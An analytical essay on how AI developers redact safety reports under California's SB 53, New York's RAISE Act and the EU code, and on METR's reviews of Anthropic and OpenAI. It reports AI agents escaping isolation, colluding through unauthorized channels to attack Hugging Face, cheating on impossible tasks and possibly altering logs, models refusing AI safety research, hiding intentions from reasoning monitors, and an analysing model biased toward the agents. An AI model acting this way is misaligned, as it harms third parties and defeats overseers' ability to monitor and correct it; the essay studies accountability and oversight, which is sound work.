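The penalty clause also has gaps. It covers only large frontier developers, although the rules on redaction and on false statements about risk apply to all frontier developers. It also doesn't penalize failing to keep the unredacted text for five years, although a developer that destroyed the text during a lawsuit would face other legal consequences.

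Enforcement would also require staff who can judge technical claims. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly floor, cited an estimate that enforcement staff might cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That would pay for very few people, while a developer's lawyers would have the company's engineers to help explain why a redaction was necessary.

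Outsiders can do some of this work where the text is public. The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, alleges in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its own framework called for. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI could face a penalty under SB 53, which penalizes large developers that fail to follow their frameworks. The Midas Project compared the published commitment with OpenAI's safety report, which nobody outside the company could have done if OpenAI had redacted the commitment.

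### The summaries that only the state receives

Some risk information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. A large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

Under the July version of the bill, developers would have published these assessments, which cover AI systems used inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and its November assessment of Anthropic cover the same subject. California therefore gave up on public reporting in an area where outside evaluators have had some of their most important evidence redacted. Wiener presented the confidential channel to the committee as a protection for companies, along with the right to redact trade secrets.

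The business groups still objected that the office would become a target for hackers and foreign governments. The law requires the office to limit access to staff who need the information, and it exempts the summaries from public records requests.

The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it does not let the developer redact these summaries. But the developer writes them and chooses what to include. The office does not automatically receive the underlying assessment, so it cannot check a summary against the full text the way the European Commission can under the DSA.

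Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general and the office may send these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and will itself decide what to leave out to avoid compromising developers' trade secrets.

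### Redaction notices since the law took effect

Anthropic has published several redacted documents since January 2026. In a general notice at the start of its February sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that it removed some text because it "would directly increase misuse-related risk". It removed other text because it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify disclosure, the same reason it gave in its 2025 pilot report. The notice in the April report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is almost identical but omits the word "directly".

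These notices rule out some reasons for the redactions, such as a request from the government, and disclose that technical employees and some outside reviewers could see the missing text. But when a notice at the front gives two reasons joined by "or", the reader cannot tell which one applies to a particular gap. The notice also does not describe the character of anything removed or indicate whether it was one number or forty pages.

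Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, explains less about why material was redacted but shows more clearly where it was. The entry "[Appendix redacted]" sits between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of its model weights, so a reader might guess that it concerns security. SB 53 would require a fuller explanation. Anthropic could have printed a general title and the reason for the redaction, unless even the title would have done harm.

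None of this shows that Anthropic broke the law, because the redaction clause may not cover these notices. In a footnote to its February risk report, Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's specific definitions of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced in December 2025. If a developer puts its most detailed risk analysis in a voluntary report and publishes a more general document to meet its legal duties, it may have little to redact in the legal document. The explanations that SB 53 requires would then be missing from the reports where readers most need them.

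### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have let a developer redact its published safety protocol but given the state access to a fuller copy. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested a version redacted only where federal law required it, without first filing a lawsuit or suspecting a violation.

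Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act relies on published frameworks like California's and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also appear to remove the special right to a nearly unredacted copy, which would leave the full version with the developer, as in California. New York still gets incident reports sooner than California, within 72 hours.

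An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act included independent audits, and California's privacy committee cited it in July 2025 when arguing for a similar clause. Neither state adopted one. This fits the finding of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the more ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

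### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a regulator much more than SB 53 does. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused.

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer of the most capable models writes a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. It gives both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer submits the framework unredacted and may redact the model report only where national security law requires it.

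The public is entitled only to summarized versions of the two documents, and only if, and as far as, publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The developer may remove anything from these summaries that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is a broader category than the trade secrets covered by SB 53. The code does not require the developer to mark or describe what it has removed.

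An AI Office official can therefore compare the summary with the original. In California, readers may get an explanation that no official has checked against the missing text. The two duties are compatible, and a developer that sells the same model in the EU and California could be subject to both. The AI Office would then have a fuller account of the model's risks than California's attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53.

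The code also deals with outside evaluators more directly than SB 53 does. The model report must include or link to any available reports by independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Because the code respects existing confidentiality agreements, evaluators can publish only what their contracts permit.

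## Anthropic's risk reports: the company redacts and an outside reviewer judges the cuts

Under SB 53, readers mostly have to rely on a developer's own explanation of why it redacted something. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, both the full text of a risk report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic has written the practice into its safety policy. But Anthropic still makes the final decision on redactions, and it has not promised an outside review of every report.

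### The 2025 pilot

The pilot report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Its policy did not yet require such a report, and Anthropic (2025) described the outside review as a trial run for "a potential future accountability process".

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic completed its main draft and sent it to a small team at METR, along with the proposed redactions and replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It could also comment publicly on the redactions, as long as it did not reveal confidential information.

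METR then asked for evidence that the draft lacked. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, which is one place monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

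An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The final version, finished on October 28, listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that this check was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve the review's conclusions.

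### METR's answers on the four criteria

Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four criteria: scope, justification, balance and materiality.

Scope means the general nature and extent of the redactions. METR called them relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of some internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurs in the text, an assurance that readers of a DSA audit don't get.

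The reviewer says whether it agrees with the company's public justification for the redactions. Anthropic gave two reasons, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that the redacted text fit them. METR thought competitors could plausibly benefit from the redacted details, but it did not say which reason applied to which passage.

METR judged balance by whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency, and thought they were. Its impression was that publishing the redacted text would in each case have had a marginal or even negative effect on transparency or safety. Under the DSA, a platform weighs similar interests without an outside reviewer.

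The materiality criterion is narrow because it covers only redactions that are material to the reviewer's disagreements with the report. Suppose a redacted test result alone convinces a reviewer that a model is safe. The reviewer then has no disagreement, so the redaction would not count as material, even though readers are missing the decisive evidence. METR took the more useful approach of looking for redactions that were material to its assessment of the report's claims, whether or not it disagreed with them, and found two.

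### The estimate of compute growth

Both of these redactions concerned how much Anthropic's models had changed. One was an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms counts as a ninefold increase. The other redaction covered details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1.

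Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 resembled earlier models whose weaknesses the company knew well, so a hidden leap in ability was unlikely. The less effective compute had grown since those models, the stronger this argument would be. The comparison with Opus 4.1 mattered because Anthropic wanted its conclusions to cover that model too. But these compute comparisons could also help a competitor work out how quickly Anthropic was scaling up and how efficient its methods were.

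METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the redacted information. The final public report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details about how the two models differed. METR accepted that the estimate and the details themselves should stay hidden.

Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing and that an outsider considered it important, but not how much effective compute grew. METR agreed that the conclusions applied to Opus 4.1 "based on redacted information", so readers cannot check the evidence for that judgment.

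METR could not fully check the estimate either. Anthropic at first shared little about how it had made the estimate. It later explained how it measured the gains from better methods and said whether the model's final score on a coding test matched projections from earlier in training, but METR still could not directly verify the figures. Anthropic might have told the public more by giving a broad range, such as "less than tenfold", which would have been less useful to a competitor than the exact estimate.

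### The unpublished checklist answers

METR published the questions on its checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak support for answers that covered the model's training, its behavior in tests and METR's access to it.

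The four criteria do not apply to the checklist, because Anthropic's answers were never part of the risk report and so were not redacted from it. METR therefore did not have to say whether withholding them was reasonable. The public still learned part of one answer, because METR mentioned in its review that Anthropic had acknowledged some limited training pressure on the models' reasoning.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

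Anthropic published the pilot report together with METR's review. But Anthropic (2026) released the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026, a day before METR officially began its review. The review came out in mid-March, so for about a month readers had a redacted report and no outside opinion on the redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four criteria to five redactions. Anthropic gave a reason for each in a footnote, which was more specific than the general notice at the front of the report. It labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR considered the labels appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic's reason for the fifth redaction was public safety, and METR would have added operational security.

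METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. But METR did not identify the passage, so nobody outside could press Anthropic to release that information.

The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions seem to have mattered more, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that information in the report. Some of the answers led METR to drop or soften objections. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR wanted more analysis of why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation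 is not public.

METR was able to publish other things it learned this way, and on two points its review gave more information than the risk report. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them. METR also reported that Anthropic had admitted to methodological problems in one of its sabotage tests.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR, drawing partly on private information about the changes in scale and training, thought the difference might be too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to offer strong reassurance. Before publication, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about those changes. It classed the objection as minor and said the missing information was not essential to its main conclusions. The public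 could not examine the hidden information in either review, though it had helped persuade METR that Anthropic was right in the pilot and counted against one of Anthropic's arguments here.

### A section with nothing to uncover

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found a bigger problem with the February 2026 risk report than any of the redactions. The review covers Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section, and METR gave no opinion on the report's one redacted appendix, which was outside the review.

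Anthropic based its claim mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, which it summarized in the report. METR received the questions. The most important one was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people toward reassuring answers.

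Five employees initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the model didn't meet it. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

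METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

Applying the four criteria would not have revealed any of this, because a section with no redactions cannot fail them. SB 53's duty to explain redactions likewise does not apply where nothing was redacted.

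### Reviews of the August 2026 report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, under different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

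For its November review of the section on automated research, METR worked under the same terms as in its acceleration assessment, so Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR had also seen extensive internal data beyond the report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could not block this disagreement, which was more serious than any mentioned in the lighter October review's account of how it was edited.

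### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's policy has had sections on redaction and external review since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. As of December 2, the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed was 3.4, in force since July. In that version, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and says it will "aim to" give a brief reason for each. The policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but says there may be others. The legal obligations include contracts with third parties, which SB 53 does not accept as a reason on their own.

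The policy makes an outside review mandatory only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Roughly, the model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has helped to double the pace of progress.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

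Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors) thinks it is. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

The second condition counts only redactions, which leaves a gap. METR found the public evidence on automated research inadequate in a section where it had no redactions to assess. If Anthropic published a similar section about a much more capable model, readers might again be unable to judge it, but the policy would not necessarily require a review.

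Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report. The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report by the time Anthropic published it, so METR's two reviews of that report did not result from a request made before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request a review next time.

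In a full review, the policy gives the reviewer considerable access. Anthropic may withhold text from the reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and the reviewer must address the same four criteria that METR used in the pilot. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, including a model's architecture, cost and size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They probably still could not publish the estimate of compute growth.

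Anthropic's right to veto the October review is hard to reconcile with that freedom. The lightweight review may not have counted as a full external review under the policy, or Anthropic may not have updated its agreement with METR. METR had said in March it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

### How much a reviewer can change

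METR's influence has depended on persuasion rather than formal power. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to disclose that the compute estimate existed, and revised its account of training pressure after METR asked for details. If Anthropic had refused, METR could only have said so in a review that Anthropic had the right to check before publication.

Anthropic had a veto over the 2026 reviews, but it could not have blocked METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report unnoticed, because it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way. People would still not have known which criticism Anthropic wanted to suppress.

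Anthropic also chooses the reviewer. Under its policy, the reviewer must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. The Trust must approve the choice, so management doesn't decide alone. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators too, so it doesn't have to depend on METR. A second reviewer could check the first, but having several to choose from could also make it easier to replace a critical one.

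SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The policy does not remove this objection, because Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

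METR has not called any of Anthropic's redactions in these reports unjustified. It might have found nothing seriously wrong, since the redactions in the pilot were small and those in the Opus 4.6 report had little effect on its conclusions. It might also have been reluctant to offend a company that controlled its access. Its blunt verdict on the employee survey suggests it was willing to criticize Anthropic, but that verdict was about the quality of the evidence, not a decision to keep something secret. A harder test would be a report in which Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence and METR thought the public should see it.

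## METR's 2026 reports: the evaluator writes and the company clears non-public facts

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic has already written the main document and decided what to leave out. METR also publishes its own assessments, writing the text and drawing the conclusions itself. How much say a company has over such a report depends on the contract. In 2026 METR published one report on AI agents at four companies and another on an incident at OpenAI, and the terms for the two reports gave the companies different amounts of influence over the text.

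### The older arrangement

METR has published evaluations of individual AI models since 2023, most of them in partnership with the developer. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work but accepts access to models and free use of them. It tested several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement, so it had no confidential information to protect and nobody else had a say in the text, but it also had no inside information about how the models were trained.

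In some of the partnerships, the company could review and approve the report. OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before it came out in August 2025. Besides the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, Sato listed two cuts: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI six days before publication. Sato thought the company's review was reasonable for this kind of report.

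The biggest problem with an approval right is that a company can use it to block a whole report. Readers then have no published text showing that something was cut, and a nondisclosure agreement may stop the evaluator from mentioning that it did the work. The evaluator's staff can't easily fill the gap in conversation either. In its confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, METR tells employees not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because that reveals information too.

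### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers February 16 to March 16. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. They also shared information on how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but did not think they could have made one highly robust against security and monitoring.

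The order of work limited the companies' influence. METR wrote the public report only after the companies had cleared their non-public facts, so each company decided which facts to clear before seeing the public argument. METR's private report must have given each company a good idea of what METR thought, but the company could not remove the most damaging sentence from the final text. The companies' comments on the draft led only to minor corrections and some added information.

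METR also used evidence that no company could withhold, such as its tests of public models and developers' published safety documents. It could still rely on this evidence if a company cleared very little non-public information.

A company could ask METR to anonymize a fact instead of removing it. This probably gets more facts published, since a company may agree to disclose an embarrassing incident if readers can't tell whose it was. But a customer or regulator can do little with a fact about an unnamed company. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one of the four companies.

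### The option to leave silently

Companies could withdraw silently until they cleared non-public information for the report. METR had written its private reports by then, so a company could read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to withdraw.

The four named companies stayed in the pilot, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left, or why. The redaction summary statement would not show this, because it covers only "the participating companies". If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, even an accurate report of this kind will make the industry look safer than it is.

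METR offered companies this way out because the exercise had no established template, it required them to share unusually sensitive information, and METR wanted to stay on good terms with them. Some companies might never have joined otherwise. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR could have set terms less generous to the companies by announcing the participants at the start, so that anyone could see if one was missing at the end. A company could still have left without explaining why, but people would have known to ask. Anthropic accepted something similar when it let METR announce its ongoing review of the Opus 4.6 report.

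### How the redaction summary statement works

The *Frontier Risk Report* states at the top that, except where it notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The word "additional" leaves open that the companies removed important information, but the statement means that METR has told readers about every such cut somewhere in the report.

In effect METR asks two questions about each cut. Was the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk? If it wasn't, METR need not mention it. If it was, does the report describe what is missing? Only an important cut that the report fails to describe makes the statement "qualified". (Financial auditors use the same word for an opinion that comes with a stated exception.)

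Suppose METR concludes that a company's monitoring would miss a small rogue deployment, and the company removes three things:

- An engineer's colorful account of a missed alert. METR has plenty of other evidence, so it does not mention the cut.
- The percentage of agent activity that the company monitors. METR relied heavily on the figure, and it writes in the text that the company shared the percentage but would not let it be published.
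- A serious weakness in the monitoring system. The company will not even let METR write that the missing passage is about monitoring.

The first two cuts require no caveat in the statement, but the third would require METR to warn readers at the top of the report that something important was missing and undescribed. This gives METR some leverage, because a company that rejects every description of a cut ends up with a more alarming notice on the front page.

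The first kind of cut is the "color" that METR let the companies remove without notice. METR described this material as "supporting our key claims", so removing it should make METR's public case look weaker than its private one. A reader who finds the published evidence thin might give METR some credit for this, but can't know how much.

METR left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. Any careful author might have dropped them, but METR mentioned the omissions while explaining how its relationships with companies had affected its work, which suggests that it might have included some of the claims if it had less to lose. The redaction summary statement does not cover these omissions because METR made them itself.

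The statement would also be true if a company removed the only evidence for a claim and METR then dropped the claim, because the missing evidence would no longer be important to any conclusion in the report. METR did not say that this happened in the pilot, but its wording does not rule it out.

The statement also gives no opinion on whether the companies' cuts were justified, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report found the redactions justified on balance. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR told readers only whether the cuts mattered, so a company could have removed a harmless, unimportant passage for no good reason without affecting the statement.

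### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

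OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. These terms resemble those the four companies had in the pilot, but OpenAI's right to redact covered much more of the evidence. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, all of which came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had cleared none of this material, the investigators would have had little to publish beyond what was already known.

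Some of what was already known came from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. It had published its own account on July 29, with lines of code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had no contractual power over that evidence. An outside company harmed by an AI system can publish what it knows, but most of what METR studies in its risk assessments happens inside the developer, with no outside witness.

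OpenAI redacted and commented on the investigators' drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before both reports came out on August 26. Checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their remit.

### What OpenAI removed

The private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly braces so readers could tell them from the agents' own words, with angle brackets around anything whose meaning the investigators were unsure of.

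A paraphrase still omits the agents' exact words, which are the best evidence of what they understood and intended, a subject of much of the public argument about the incident. A summary might describe both an agent that wrote "this is probably not allowed" and one that wrote "they must not find out" as having recognized that an action was out of bounds. Readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of the paraphrased excerpts, though they can check it against the thirty excerpts that OpenAI released.

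OpenAI also made smaller cuts. It removed some figures on the scale of the data, though readers still learn that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It also removed half of the name that one of the leading agents had given itself, and the report has "[big]" in its place. It is hard to tell from outside why part of a name would be intellectual property, but perhaps it contained a number that OpenAI regards as secret.

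The most significant marked redaction concerns the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. According to a bracketed note, OpenAI redacted "some context about how this model was trained and used". An outside researcher trying to learn why these agents behaved so badly would probably start with that information. The investigators evidently did not need it for the questions they had agreed to answer, which were about what the agents did.

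The investigators left out a few details themselves. OpenAI had told them which keywords it used to search for relevant transcripts, and they omitted some of these because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Those services also had an interest in what was published, though they seem to have had no formal say.

Whenever OpenAI removed something important, METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe the cut. If they could not agree, the redaction summary statement was to be qualified, but the published statement has no qualifications. The agreed notes are short and usually give intellectual property as the reason. They appear where the information is missing, which makes them more useful than the general notice at the front of Anthropic's risk reports.

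### Changes to emphasis and tone

OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They could presumably have refused, since the terms they described gave OpenAI no right to insist on these changes. But a change of emphasis can affect what readers take from a report more than the loss of a figure does. If a company persuades an evaluator to move an alarming finding from the first page to the twentieth, the redaction summary statement remains accurate because no information has been removed.

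The changes may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than three visitors could after a few days, and some of what looked alarming in a draft might have been a misunderstanding. The published report doesn't show earlier wording, so outsiders can't tell whether a change fixed an error or gave in to the company. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, by comparison, METR described its late changes as minor edits for accuracy and additions of information.

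Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were aware their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said this affected their judgment in "the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The concern is reasonable because OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in. If the report had sounded accusatory, the next company with a similar incident might have withheld its transcripts, and the public would have learned less. But the same reasoning applies to every voluntary investigation, and it always favors the company. An evaluator that concedes a little each time to protect its future access may never insist on publishing everything.

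The terms could also have limited OpenAI's reasons for withholding information. As described in the report, OpenAI's right covered any non-public information, with no exception for information that was merely embarrassing. In November, another evaluator, Apollo Research, announced terms under which OpenAI could not request a redaction simply because a finding was unfavorable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

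### Limits on dates, questions and data

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited the scope of their report before they started writing. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Forlini gave it as July 7 to 13, and virtually all the transcripts were in fact from July 7 or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after July 13, but both were out of scope.

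OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that the agents misused, and July 13 as the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators found support for the end date in the transcripts and in Hugging Face's own account. They were not allowed to check the start date, because whether a model had gained such access earlier was out of scope.

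The cutoff also weakened a finding about the days that were in scope. OpenAI collected the record of the agents' messages on July 20, but by July 19 some agents had gained enough access that they could probably have edited or deleted earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the record much, but they had no transcripts from those later days to check this against.

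The report answers seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the hacking test had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair but also the most likely to direct some of the blame at a test that other people had designed. The investigators found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

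The questions that the investigators agreed not to answer are at least as interesting:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behavior arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good

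METR had raised the first three itself in a proposal for investigating such incidents, published the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. So METR could justify accepting a limited scope in July, but only if someone investigates the rest later.

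The data were also limited, but the investigators got OpenAI to provide more. They first had two days at its offices and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the limitations of this selection in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test the new set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity. Being able to report such limitations gives an evaluator a way to get more evidence, provided the company allows their publication.

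OpenAI did not give the investigators the research model itself, which it said it had also shut off from its own researchers. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not run it again under different conditions. They had too much text to read in the time available, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it. Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the investigators' warning that relying on Sol could weaken their work. They had found it biased toward the agents it was analyzing and could not rule out that it had misled them.

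For a company that wants to avoid embarrassment, limiting the scope has advantages over redaction. A finding that OpenAI redacts still exists in the private report, and a court or regulator might demand to see it, but if OpenAI excludes the question, no outsider produces a finding. A narrow scope also leaves no redactions to list in the redaction summary statement. However, OpenAI let the investigators publish the limits, which they did at length, so readers know which questions remain open.

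The report was still more informative than OpenAI's own. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's account omitted the prompt it had given the agents and all of the agents' messages. The investigators summarized the instructions and quoted both messages and reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found METR's far more revealing. METR told Forlini that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". The access to transcripts and staff does seem a good precedent, but a company choosing the dates and excluding its own safeguards does not.

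### What a clean statement tells a reader

METR's notices from 2026 look different when set beside the powers the companies had.

| Report | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Remove or anonymize its non-public facts | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
| Wijk and colleagues on Hugging Face, August | Redact any non-public information | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
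| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions |
| METR on research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence missing; all important cuts described |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, over which it had less. This is probably because METR had seen much more by November, including data that could have helped competitors. A report may therefore have no redactions because the company was generous or because the evaluator never saw anything worth redacting.

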